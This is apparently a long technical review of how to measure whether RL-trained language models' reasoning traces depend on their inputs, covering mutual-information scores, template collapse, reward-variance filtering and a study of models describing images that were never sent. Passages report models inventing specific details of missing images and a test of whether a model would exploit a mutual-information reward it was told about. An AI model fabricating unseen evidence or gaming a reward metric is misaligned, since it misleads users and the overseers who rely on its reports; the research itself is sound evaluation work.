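Subtracting a marginal score from a matched one predates large language models. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used this difference to address chatbots' habit of answering almost everything with "I don't know". Their network, trained on film subtitles, gave that reply to "what is your name?" an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert", so a program that picks the most probable reply will choose "I don't know" over the informative answer.

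Li and colleagues instead ranked a reply T to a message S by

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

where λ sets how heavily to penalize replies that are common regardless of the message. With λ = 1, this is the matched score minus the marginal score for a single text. By Bayes' theorem it also equals log p(S|T) − log p(S), so penalizing generic replies amounts to favoring replies from which one could guess the message. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) spells out the intuition: because "I don't know" can answer anything, it is "hard to guess the original input question". Retrieval accuracy turns that guess into a test with a fixed list of candidates.

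They tried both forms of the formula. Subtracting log p(T) directly also penalized fluent sentences and led to ungrammatical replies, so they limited the penalty to the first few words. The other form reordered a long list of candidate replies using a second network trained to predict messages from replies. On Twitter conversations, it raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270 and BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22.

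Dialogue researchers also noticed that varied replies can still be uninformative. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives the examples "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest". A chatbot that alternated between such phrases would show a small-scale version of template collapse. The paper's remedy was to train the chatbot with the help of a backward model that predicts the message from the reply.

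Later research tries to reconstruct the prompt itself. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a system to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a language model's next-token probabilities. Reconstruction was possible even when they could see only the model's text, provided they could query it often enough. *PTP* (2026) trains a model on reversed text, so that it predicts the previous token and can work backwards from a response to a prompt. Cross-scoring only has to choose among the prompts in a batch, which is much easier than writing one out from scratch. Failing to identify the source among eight candidates is therefore a stronger sign that the trace lacks information about its prompt than failing to reconstruct it.

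### Related scores in 2026

Other work uses nearly the same quantity for different purposes. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) averages log p(y|x) − log p(y) over prompts x and responses y to compare how strongly different models' responses depend on their prompts. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) computes this difference for individual responses and uses it to adjust the settings of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Its log p(y) is the model's log-probability for the response without a prompt, so the method needs no batch of other prompts.

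Anwar and colleagues make such a score part of the reward. In one of their experiments, a model writes a trace and then translates a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean. The program samples 16 attempts per prompt and estimates, per token, how much better each trace matches its own Lean code than the code from the other attempts. It multiplies this estimate by 30 and caps the result at 1, so an estimate of about 0.033 earns the full bonus. The comparison is contrastive, like cross-scoring, but all 16 attempts share one prompt, so it measures the link between trace and output. A high value is not evidence that either one fits the original statement.

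Other papers have so far adopted the diagnosis in *RAGEN-2* more readily than its score. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of agents that search for information to answer questions, cites *RAGEN-2* among explanations for unstable training but does not use the score. It describes the failure as outputs degenerating into "a fixed, question-agnostic template". "Question-agnostic" is accurate, but "fixed" fits low-entropy collapse better than template collapse.

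## What the mutual information score can miss

Cross-scoring compares a trace only with the prompts in its own batch. In a batch of eight, a trace needs only enough detail to distinguish its prompt from the other seven, and further detail doesn't raise the score. The score can therefore stay high even when the reasoning comes to depend much less on the input.

### The ceiling

The whole-trace score cannot exceed log P, where P is the number of prompts in the batch. The trace's average probability across the batch includes its probability after the true prompt, so the average is at least 1/P of that probability. The maximum score is 2.08 nats for 8 prompts and 4.16 nats for 64.

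The true mutual information can be much larger, because its upper limit is the entropy of all the prompts the agent might receive. Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 equally likely Sokoban boards. At first, every trace identifies its exact board. Later the agent distinguishes only 50 equally common types of board and draws on the same remarks for all boards of a type. The table shows how this loss, and more severe ones, would affect cross-scoring results if the program broke ties at random.

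| What the trace reveals | True mutual information | Score, 8 prompts | Retrieval accuracy, 8 prompts | Retrieval accuracy, 64 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact board | 9.21 nats | 2.08 nats | 100% | 100% |
| One of 50 types | 3.91 nats | 1.98 nats | 93% | 57% |
| One of 10 types | 2.30 nats | 1.65 nats | 71% | 16% |
| Nothing | 0 nats | 0 nats | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Replacing the exact board with one of 50 types removes more than half of the information, but in a batch of eight the score falls by only 0.1 nats. The loss is clear in a batch of 64. A program could score the usual 128 traces against 64 prompts without generating attempts for the extra prompts. This takes 8,192 scores instead of 1,024.

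The unprotected Sokoban agent's retrieval accuracy was 54 percent. By the same arithmetic, traces that revealed only which of five types a board belonged to would score about the same, at 52 percent. An agent that wrote a fully specific trace 47 percent of the time and pure boilerplate otherwise would also score 54 percent. Retrieval accuracy cannot distinguish these two cases, even though thebimodal agent's traces would have nearly three times as much mutual information with the 10,000 boards as the type-only traces.

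*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proved that keeping the true prompt in the batch average gives a lower bound on mutual information, and that leaving it out gives an upper bound. In the earlier example with four boards, trace A described its own board and trace B gave only general advice. If those boards were a sample from a large pool, trace A would contribute 1.39 nats to the lower bound and about 31 to the upper bound, while trace B would contribute 0.09 and 0.13. The bounds hold for averages over many batches, not for single traces, but the same pattern holds in general, with the bounds close together when traces are generic and far apart when traces are specific. A low score is therefore much better evidence of collapse than a high score is of rich dependence on the input.

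A better formula would not remove the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018) show in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if a method returns a valid lower bound 99 percent of the time, whatever the distribution, it will almost never return more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples, or 14.7 nats from 128 samples. This is because a sample can easily miss rare cases. Even if one board in eight called for exactly the same trace, there would be a 39 percent chance that none of the other seven boards in a batch did. The theorem covers methods that use only samples. The cross-scoring program also uses the model's probabilities, so the exact limit does not apply to it, but it still has no information about boards outside the batch.

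*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. Certifying 20 nats would take about 485 million samples. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) uses a similar estimate on physical systems, where the ceiling is not a problem because the true value is at most a few bits. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating the two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This estimate has no ceiling, but it may be too high or too low.

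### Shorter traces

The lower bound applies to the whole-trace score. Wang and colleagues also divide each trace's score by its length, which reduces the ceiling to log P divided by the number of tokens. With eight prompts, the ceiling is 0.0052 nats per token for a 400-token trace and 0.0208 for a 100-token trace. An agent's score would quadruple if it cut its traces from 400 to 100 tokens and each prompt could still be identified perfectly from its trace, but the score would stay the same if the traces carried half as much information in half as many tokens.

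This matters because traces became shorter in all eight runs whose lengths Wang and colleagues plotted. The bias cannot explain the decline they found in the per-token estimate, because if the per-token score falls while traces shorten, the information per trace falls even faster. But it could hide a milder decline in another run. Retrieval accuracy has the opposite bias, because it depends on the evidence accumulated over the whole trace. If each token adds an average of 0.02 nats of evidence for the true prompt over another, the total is 8 nats after 400 tokens but only 2 after 100, and chance can reverse the smaller total more easily.

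Z-scoring corrects the length effect only partly, at best. The program divides by σ, the standard deviation of the marginal scores, which tends to grow as traces get shorter because averages over fewer tokens fluctuate more. If the tokens' log-probabilities were independent, cutting traces to a quarter of their length would double σ, so the z-score would double instead of quadrupling. But if σ mostly reflects lasting differences between traces, such as some plans being more predictable than others, it would hardly change, and the z-score would rise almost fourfold. σ also shrinks when all traces become about equally predictable, which raises the z-score even if the traces depend on their prompts no more than before.

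### Traces that quote the prompt

A trace can reach the maximum score without containing any reasoning. Suppose an agent copies the board into its trace and always adds the same advice, to plan carefully and push the box toward the target. The copied board is far more probable after its own prompt than after any other, so retrieval accuracy is 100 percent. Wang and colleagues exclude action tokens and boundary markers from the trace, but not text copied from the prompt.

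Reasoning traces often quote the prompt. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a trained classifier to detect traces that begin by restating the question, and found them in 71 to 86 percent of traces from three open reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured verbatim copying in seven models as the share of three-token sequences in a trace that also occur in the prompt. The test used arithmetic problems with the relevant numbers scattered through long filler text. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the overlap ranged from 20.0 to 43.7 percent, and at 64,000 tokens it reached 70.8 percent in Qwen-3.5-Plus. Three-token matches include ordinary phrases, but at 64,000 tokens more than half of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's traces also came from the prompt.

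Traces that copied more of the prompt were less likely to reach the right answer. On the longest problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 55 to 64 percent of the time when its ten-token overlap stayed below 40 percent. Above that level, accuracy fell to 11 percent and then to zero, while the traces grew from about 21,000 to more than 58,000 tokens. The pattern persisted when the researchers compared problems with the same number of reasoning steps. They did not cross-score the traces, but long copied passages would make a trace easy to match to its prompt if the filler differed between problems. The traces that are easiest to match on such a task could therefore be the most likely to end in a wrong answer.

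One remedy is to mask copied text before scoring, but this would also remove copying that can help the model solve the problem. Fang and colleagues divided each prompt into filler and the facts needed for the solution, and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more of the facts and less of the filler in its correct traces. When Hao and colleagues inserted a restatement of the question into failed traces, accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points in two reasoning models, but not in a base model without reasoning training.

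There is also a technical difficulty. Call the copied part of the trace C and the rest R. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;C) + I(X;R|C)

A program could keep the quotation and count only the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens, which corresponds to the last term. But if the agent has copied the whole board, the model can read the board from the quotation even after the wrong prompt. A plan made for that board would then be about equally probable after every prompt, so even a carefully reasoned trace would score close to zero. The last term is zero whenever C determines X.

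Deleting the quotation avoids this, but the model would probably not have written the text that remains. Hao and colleagues removed restatements averaging about 219 tokens from the traces of an 8-billion-parameter model. The log-probability of the remaining text fell by 1.14 nats per token in correct traces and 1.29 in wrong ones. Some of this drop would cancel in cross-scoring, because the deletion affects the scores after every prompt. Still, the drop is more than 50 times the largest per-token difference possible for a 100-token trace in a batch of eight.

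If the batch contained near-identical prompts, such as boards that differed only in the position of one box, the program could no longer match traces by topic or general vocabulary. It could still identify the prompt from a board copied into the trace. To prevent this, one could edit the copied board to agree with each candidate prompt before scoring the rest of the trace, so that only the plan could fail to match the prompt. Researchers do not appear to have published tests of any of these remedies for cross-scoring.

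Fang and colleagues instead changed the training, adding a reward for overlap with the relevant facts and a penalty for overlap with the filler. This raised average scores on five benchmarks by up to 4.6 points over training on accuracy alone, and it reduced copying. The method requires knowing in advance which parts of the prompt matter.

Copying is also an obvious way to exploit a mutual information reward. Anwar and colleagues rewarded mutual information between the trace and the output. They checked whether models copied the output into the trace and found no cases in their main experiment. They then trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, for 500 steps with a prompt that described the estimator and how to exploit it. The model rarely exploited it, and its average mutual information was barely different from that under an ordinary prompt. This is mildly reassuring for methods that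 reward the score. *RAGEN-2*, however, only monitors the score and does not reward it, so any quoting there has other causes.

### An agent's own history

Because an agent's prompt includes its earlier reasoning, a plan repeated from the previous turn is much more probable given its own prompt than given any other. The program then matches the trace to the correct prompt even if the agent ignored the new board. The collapsed Points24 agent could have received a misleadingly high score for a similar reason, since the unfinished formula it copied might have been enough to identify many of its prompts.

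First-turn measures avoid this problem because there is no earlier reasoning, but they cannot detect reasoning that degrades later in an episode. The measure with the +0.39 correlation samples turns from the whole episode, so the problem can affect it. Separating the agent's history from the state of the world would require keeping the history fixed and changing only the latest observation.

### The model as its own scorer

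In the experiments, the model under training scores its own traces, but the paper's formal appendix assumes a fixed scorer. Poole and colleagues show that the lower bound holds for any scoring function, and that the log-probability of the trace given the prompt is an optimal choice. A model that scores its own traces computes exactly this log-probability if the sampling settings match.

The mutual information score reflects every regularity in the model's writing, including ones no reader would notice. If the model opened with "Okay" on boards with one box and "Alright" on boards with two, the choice of word would raise the score, so a high score does not show that a person could work out the problem from the trace.

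A fixed outside model would detect only the regularities that it can also predict. Its scores would be easier to compare over time, because the scorer would not change with the agent. But if the agent started using a terse notation of its own, the outside model's score could fall even though the notation still depended on the board. Scoring the same traces both ways would help distinguish a change in notation from a weaker dependence on the board, since a fall in only the outside model's score would suggest a change in notation.

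### Runs in which score and success diverge

In one Sokoban experiment in *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues kept all eight prompts but updated the model only on the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards for each prompt. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, while the listed mutual information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. (The text describes keeping the top eight and bottom eight attempts, which would be all 16, but the table's total of 64 attempts implies eight per prompt.) The gain amounts to 20 more puzzles solved out of 512, which could partly be luck, but success clearly did not collapse along with the score.

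It is unclear what that score measures. The researchers label the column only "MI Proxy", a name they use for retrieval accuracy in another table. The column lists 1.80 for the run that filtered whole prompts by reward variance and reached 23.6 percent success. That value cannot be a retrieval accuracy, which never exceeds 1, and it could be a per-token estimate only if the traces were one token long. It could be a whole-trace estimate, which can reach 2.08 nats with eight prompts, or a z-score. If the column gives whole-trace estimates, 0.20 means that the traces revealed about a tenth of the possible information, but a z-score of 0.20 would not show how much they revealed.

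The table of twelve Sokoban runs does use retrieval accuracy. The run that selected prompts by trace length had the highest accuracy and the lowest success. The most successful run had the lowest accuracy, and it kept every prompt whose reward variance was at least a fifth of the highest in the batch. Wang and colleagues also report that success fell below 1 percent at some point during training in five of the twelve runs, including the one that selected prompts by trace length. Retrieval accuracy averaged 67 percent in those five runs and 70 percent in the seven stable ones. So one high reading at a run's peak is little assurance that the run will stay stable.

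A correlation of +0.39 allows many such exceptions. If score and success both follow a roughly normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen runs would be the more successful one about 63 percent of the time. The paper's text gives neither the number of runs nor a confidence interval. With 20 runs, a 95 percent interval would be about −0.06 to 0.71, and with 50 runs it would be about 0.13 to 0.60. The +0.39 is also the best result among several related measures, so the correlation would probably be lower on new runs.

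The correlation is a reason to prefer mutual information to entropy when monitoring runs like these, but it does not provide a threshold below which reasoning has failed or show that raising the score would improve the agent. The length filter, for example, raised retrieval accuracy from 54 to 91 percent, while peak success went from 17 to 16 percent.

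## Why training can erase the input from the reasoning

When every rollout of a prompt earns about the same reward, the reward carries no information about which reasoning worked. Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to such prompts. They argue that other terms in the training objective still change the model, and that these changes gradually remove whatever in the reasoning was specific to each prompt.

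### What remains when rewards are equal

Their training objective combines three terms:

expected advantage − λ_KL · D(π‖π_ref) + λ_H · H(π)

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. The KL penalty grows as the model π departs from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The entropy bonus favors spreading probability over more tokens. These two terms, called regularizers, don't depend on the reward, and the coefficients λ_KL and λ_H set their strength.

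The task gradient is the change in the model's parameters that the rewards call for. For a prompt x with G rollouts τ, it is

g_task(x) = (1/G) · Σ_g (R_g − R̄) · ∇ log π(τ_g|x)

Here R_g is the reward of rollout g, R̄ is the average over the group, and ∇ log π(τ_g|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more probable. If all 16 attempts at a Sokoban board fail with the same score, every difference R_g − R̄ is zero and so is the sum. The board then affects the model only through the regularizers.

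According to Wang and colleagues, the regularizers' gradients are about the same size for every prompt, so their share of the update grows as the task gradient shrinks. The entropy bonus can keep the traces varied, which would explain why conditional entropy stays high. The problem also worsens over time, because a model whose behavior has settled tends to get the same reward on every attempt at a prompt. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the number of prompts with no reward variance rose during training.

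Luck is the other problem, because two equally good traces can earn different rewards, which produces a useless gradient. The researchers therefore describe each prompt by a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the useful part of the task gradient, and the noise is the part due to luck plus the regularizers' gradient.

### A limit on the task gradient

The central theorem limits the size of the expected task gradient:

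‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R|x) · C(x)

Var(R|x) is the reward variance, and C(x) is the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π. C(x) is constant with respect to the reward but can differ between prompts. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares.

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time, 0.24 for one it solves once in 16 attempts, and 0 for one it always or never solves. The limit on the gradient falls in proportion to the standard deviation.

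*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already shown this for language models, including those trained with PPO. It also explains why optimizers that rescale the gradient don't help. They rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

GRPO is a partial exception, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. The resulting advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, unless all rewards are equal, so the limit no longer shrinks. In Sokoban, where each move costs 0.1 points, 16 failures that differ by a move or two can produce as strong an update as eight successes and eight failures. Wang and colleagues show in an appendix that this division amplifies noise on prompts with low reward variance, so under GRPO these prompts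 mostly produce noisy gradients instead of weak ones.

A second theorem states that the signal-to-noise ratio of the task gradient is at most √G · √Var(R|x) / σ, where σ² is the reward variance that remains once the trace is fixed. But the total variance includes σ², so with G = 16 rollouts this limit never falls below 4, even if the reward is pure chance and there is no signal. The proof allows a tighter limit that replaces the total variance with the variance across traces of each trace's average reward, and the same substitution tightens the first theorem. The variance between rollouts can overstate how much the reward depends on the trace, and that dependence is what matters for the trace.

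### From weak gradients to templates

A lemma connects templates to mutual information. If shared text replaces a fraction α of a model's traces, at most a fraction 1 − α of the mutual information between prompt and trace remains. Less remains if the shared text resembles the usual traces. For example, with four equally likely prompts and a distinct trace for each, replacing half the traces with new boilerplate leaves 1 of the 2 bits. Replacing half with random picks from the four original traces leaves only 0.45 bits, because a reader can't tell which traces were picked at random.

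The lemma describes what happens once shared text has entered the traces. The claim that regularizers put it there depends on the experiments, not on the lemma or the limit on the task gradient.

### Gradients, quartiles and noise

Wang and colleagues sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the size of the task gradient and the regularizers' gradient in each group. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the regularizers' gradient stayed flat. In one place, the paper describes the task gradient in the lowest groups as nearly vanishing, and in another as still substantial but almost useless.

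Regularizer gradients of the same size can still change the model in different ways for different prompts, so a flat gradient size does not show that the regularizers are input-agnostic. Comparing the gradients' directions across prompts would test that claim better, as would applying only the regularizers' update and measuring retrieval accuracy before and after.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained four Sokoban agents, each on a single quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance.

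| Prompts used for updates | Success | Mutual information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The score falls at every step. Success does not, contrary to the paper's description, since the two lower quarters differ by fewer than two puzzles out of 512. The results show two levels, with the upper half of the prompts useful and the lower half nearly useless. This fits the variances, which were close to zero throughout the lower half.

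The experiment shows that the choice of prompts matters, but prompts with little reward variance also differ in other ways. Many are boards the agent never solves. An agent trained only on those boards would learn little even without regularizers, and its traces might be less specific because it never learned to plan. The score of 0.73 is also far from collapse if it is a retrieval accuracy, since chance is 12.5 percent. Under this account, an agent trained almost entirely on regularization and noise should score lower.

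Another pair of Sokoban runs comes closer to the predicted pattern. Updating on the half of the prompts with the most reward variance gave 44 percent success, 89 percent retrieval accuracy and an entropy of 1.47. Updating on the other half gave 29 percent success, 47 percent retrieval accuracy and an entropy of 5.31. Low retrieval accuracy with high entropy is the pattern expected from template collapse. But the agent trained on the low-variance half outperformed the one trained on all prompts, which peaked at 17 percent success. This is hard to explain if updates on low-variance prompts are what damages the agent.

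To test the effect of noise, Wang and colleagues randomized a growing share of moves in FrozenLake. They report that success and mutual information fell as the noise increased, while conditional entropy rose. Filtering out low-variance prompts helped until about half the moves were random, and its advantage disappeared at 80 to 100 percent. This supports the signal-to-noise account, because differences in reward that come from luck should not help the agent learn. It is weaker evidence about regularizers, because when moves rarely go where the agent intends, a plan for the specific map earns little more reward than a generic one, and the agent has less incentive to read the map.

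### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The proposed remedy is to skip the uninformative prompts. After sampling the rollouts, the program computes each prompt's reward variance, ranks the prompts by it, and keeps the fewest top-ranked prompts that account for at least 90 percent of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 10. The first two add up to 9.2, so the program updates the model on those and ignores the other six.

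The number of prompts the method keeps therefore varies from batch to batch, and averaged 3.2 out of eight in one Sokoban experiment. The method requires at least two rollouts per prompt but no additional model. It cut the time per training step by 26 to 41 percent because fewer rollouts entered the update. Before the theory was developed, RAGEN, the 2025 project that preceded *RAGEN-2*, had found that keeping only prompts with widely varying rewards delayed or prevented collapse.

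With PPO and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtering raised peak success by 16.0 points in Sokoban, from 12.9 percent, and by 10.9 points in FrozenLake, from 67.0 percent. It made almost no difference in MetaMathQA (+0.6 points) and Countdown (0.0 points), where the agent already solved more than 90 percent of problems. Across the 40 combinations of algorithm, model and task in the main comparison, success rose in 30, stayed the same in two and fell in eight.

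Most of the losses were about 1 point or less. The largest was in FrozenLake with GRPO, where success fell 3.0 points from 70.9 percent. Another table shows a 5.0-point loss for a run with larger batches. Wang and colleagues explain that the prompts in that run had similar reward variances, so the filter discarded useful prompts. The standard deviation of the variances was only 0.33 times their mean, compared with 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped. The researchers suggest checking this ratio on one batch before training. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, and a 3-point difference on 512 test prompts could be due to chance.

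The Sokoban gain is too large for that, but its size is uncertain. For the same model with eight prompts and 16 rollouts each, different tables in the paper give gains of 8.0, 10.7, 16.0 and about 20 points. Using more prompts per batch may also achieve some of the gain without filtering. With the total fixed at 128 rollouts, an unfiltered agent that saw 128 prompts once each reached 23.6 percent, the same as a filtered agent that saw eight prompts 16 times each. Filtering still helped in the batches between these extremes, and 32 prompts with four rollouts each gave 27.4 percent. But the usual baseline seems to do poorly partly because each batch has so few different boards.

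### Do the regularizers erase the input?

"Input-agnostic" describes the entropy bonus better than the KL penalty. The bonus is highest when every token is equally probable, and that distribution is the same for every prompt. Whether a moderate bonus reduces mutual information depends on how the extra variety is spread:

change in I(X;Z) = change in H(Z) − change in H(Z|X)

If the bonus raises conditional entropy by 1 bit and total entropy by only 0.4, mutual information falls by 0.6 bits. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible, but it isn't inevitable. If a model goes from one distinct trace per prompt to two, both entropies rise by 1 bit and mutual information doesn't change.

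The KL penalty pulls toward the reference model, and the reference model responds to its input. Its pull on a Sokoban board is toward the traces the reference would write for that board. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which extends the limit on the gradient to training with a KL penalty, treats the penalty as part of the reward:

r(x,y) − λ · ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

When all outputs y earn the same reward r, only the logarithm can vary, and it is zero for every output if the model matches the reference. On such a prompt, the penalty has no effect unless the model has moved away from the reference, in which case it pulls the model back. The penalty cannot start a collapse by itself, and it would tend to restore whatever input dependence the reference had.

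*RAGEN-2* makes a similar point in an appendix, proving that a model close enough to its reference in KL divergence must have nearly the same mutual information. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is far too loose to use in practice. For 400-token traces and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.01 nats would still allow a change of about 675 nats. But their experiments agree with the direction of the argument. In plots of further mutual information measures, the scores fell sharply in the unprotected run and stayed stable when the researchers added entropy or KL regularization. If these terms were erasing the input, adding more of them should have made the scores fall further.

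The unprotected run may not have had a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues followed the RAGEN defaults except where they say otherwise, and for their main runs they state an entropy coefficient of 0.001 but no KL coefficient. RAGEN's *Configuration Files*, which document an earlier release of the training software, set the entropy coefficient to 0.001 and the KL coefficients to 0.

The best reply on their behalf is that noise is the main cause. They prove that if updates have no consistent direction, the expected squared distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps. Such drift could well damage the parts of the model that fit its reasoning to the prompt, and a KL penalty would limit the drift. That would explain why adding the penalty preserved the score and why filtering helps, since it removes updates that are mostly noise. It doesn't explain as easily why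 a stronger entropy bonus also preserved the score.

Part of the original claim is defensible, because the KL penalty does little to discourage generic text. If the reference model writes generic remarks in 10 percent of its traces for every prompt, a model that writes only those remarks, in the same relative proportions, diverges from the reference by only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per trace. A weak penalty therefore permits a collapse that something else has caused.

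Results from translation also suggest that the KL penalty is not essential. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to reason before translating. The traces shrank to 100 tokens or fewer with or without a KL penalty. In Chinese-to-English translation, three stock sentences made up about 73 percent of all traces. The most common, at 43 percent, was a statement that the model would identify the key phrases and then construct a coherent English sentence. With so few templates, this looks more like low-entropy collapse than template collapse, but the traces had clearly lost most of their connection to the source text.

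In their final method, Ye and colleagues first trained the model on about 7,000 worked examples, with short reasoning for easy sentences and long reasoning for hard ones. With this training, the penalty did increase the average output length, from 130 tokens to between 254 and 282, while translation quality hardly changed. Output length doesn't measure input dependence, but the contrast is what one would expect if a KL penalty preserves the reference model's habits, good or bad.

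### Explanations without regularizers

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) propose a different source of instability. In household tasks and online shopping, the model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts often overlap, so lowering the probability of a failed attempt also lowers the probability of similar successful ones. The model's distribution then flattens, entropy surges, and the agent repeats sentences and selects product attributes that are not on the page. Once the attempts become more varied, they interfere less with each other, and entropy falls until the next surge.

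This mechanism can raise entropy without an entropy bonus. It needs rollouts with different rewards, because advantages are zero when all rewards are equal, so filtering for high reward variance would not remove it. The researchers instead added a training term that pushes the representations of successful and failed attempts apart. This term raised success in the shopping task by 3.13 points for a Qwen model, and it restored success to 79.69 percent for a Llama model whose training had collapsed to zero. The researchers did not measure mutual information, so their results explain unstable entropy better than template collapse. However, choosing attributes that a page does not list is a way of ignoring the input.

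*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes some sudden failures to misuse of the special tokens that mark tool calls, and finds that imitation training beforehand makes these failures less likely. An agent can avoid such formatting failures while its reasoning still ignores the input.

Wei and colleagues offer the closest competing explanation, that the card-playing agent's thoughts drifted because the rewards depended only on its actions. The corrector's success fits both this explanation and the signal-to-noise account, because a corrected thought also supplies a strong, prompt-specific signal at every step. Filtering is better evidence for telling the two apart, because it doesn't evaluate thoughts, yet in Sokoban it kept retrieval accuracy much higher than in the unprotected run. Leaving thoughts unsupervised is therefore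 not enough to cause an equally severe collapse.

The translation experiment is hard to explain with a theory based on reward variance. The reward was a graded measure of translation quality, so rollouts would rarely have received equal rewards, and quality rose throughout training while the reasoning turned into stock phrases. The model could evidently translate straight from the source sentence. Rewards differed because the translations differed, and if the trace doesn't affect the expected reward, the expected task gradient on the trace is zero however much the rewards vary. The tighter version of the theorem covers this case. The case also makes Wei and colleagues' diagnosis more exact: outcome rewards can supervise a thought, but only to the extent that the outcome depends on it.

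Four training runs on Sokoban would help separate these accounts. No run would evaluate the thoughts. Two would use prompts with high reward variance and two would use prompts with low reward variance, and one run in each pair would have both regularizers switched off. Retrieval accuracy on a shared set of boards would show which agents had collapsed. If regularizers erase the input, only the low-variance run that includes them should collapse. If noise erases it, both low-variance runs should collapse. If unsupervised thoughts drift regardless of reward variance and regularizers, all four runs should collapse.

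The program could also test whether the reward depends on the trace by sampling several actions after each trace and comparing the average reward across traces. If traces lose their connection to the board on prompts where these averages are nearly equal but individual rewards still vary widely, then filtering by total reward variance selects the wrong prompts. The remedy would then have to make the outcome depend on the reasoning or reward the reasoning directly.

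## Taking the image away

In a prompt swap, researchers change the input in a controlled way and compare the traces before and after. The most extreme swap removes part of the input. Images suit this test because researchers can remove the picture without changing the wording of the question. If a model reasons about an X-ray the same way with and without the image, the image had little effect on its reasoning.

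### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions came from 20 categories, including chest X-rays, license plates and paintings, and the prompts didn't mention that the images were missing. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, the tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did neither in more than 60 percent of their replies. The researchers call such a reply a mirage. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages in 90 to 100 percent of replies.

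Many of the replies were specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the license plate of a nonexistent car as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, and it named a disease more often than it answered "normal". Only the kind of image named in the prompt changed, so the variety of diagnoses within each kind came from sampling alone, as in template collapse.

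These rates have limits. The judge checked only whether a response acknowledged the missing image or expressed doubt, so a short, confident answer counted as a mirage even if it described nothing. The diagnosis prompts stated that one image was attached, which gave the model a reason to respond as if there were one. Mirages were also less common in the companies' chat products than through their APIs. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

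### Right answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models six benchmarks of questions about medical images, academic diagrams and videos, once with the images and once without. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99 percent across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

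Some of this accuracy is luck, because most of the questions are multiple-choice. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44 percent correctly (456 questions) without the images and 61.5 percent with them. Random guessing among five options would get 20 percent. By the paper's own counts, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32 percent on MicroVQA without images and 69 percent with them, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model's accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them.

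Accuracy without the image is evidence of how well a model can answer from the question's text alone. A model that can do this may still examine the image when it has one, and its trace may describe that image correctly. The traces themselves are more relevant here. The researchers found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in traces written with and without images, but they support this with examples rather than a blind test in which readers or a classifier tried to tell the two apart.

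Traces written with an image could depend on it even if no reader could tell them from traces written without one. An accurate description of one slide and an invented description of another can look equally convincing to someone who has seen neither slide. Wei and colleagues could recognize their card-playing agent's invented hands only because they had the cards to compare. *Mirage* shows that a trace alone is poor evidence that the model used an image, but it does not show that models ignore the images they receive.

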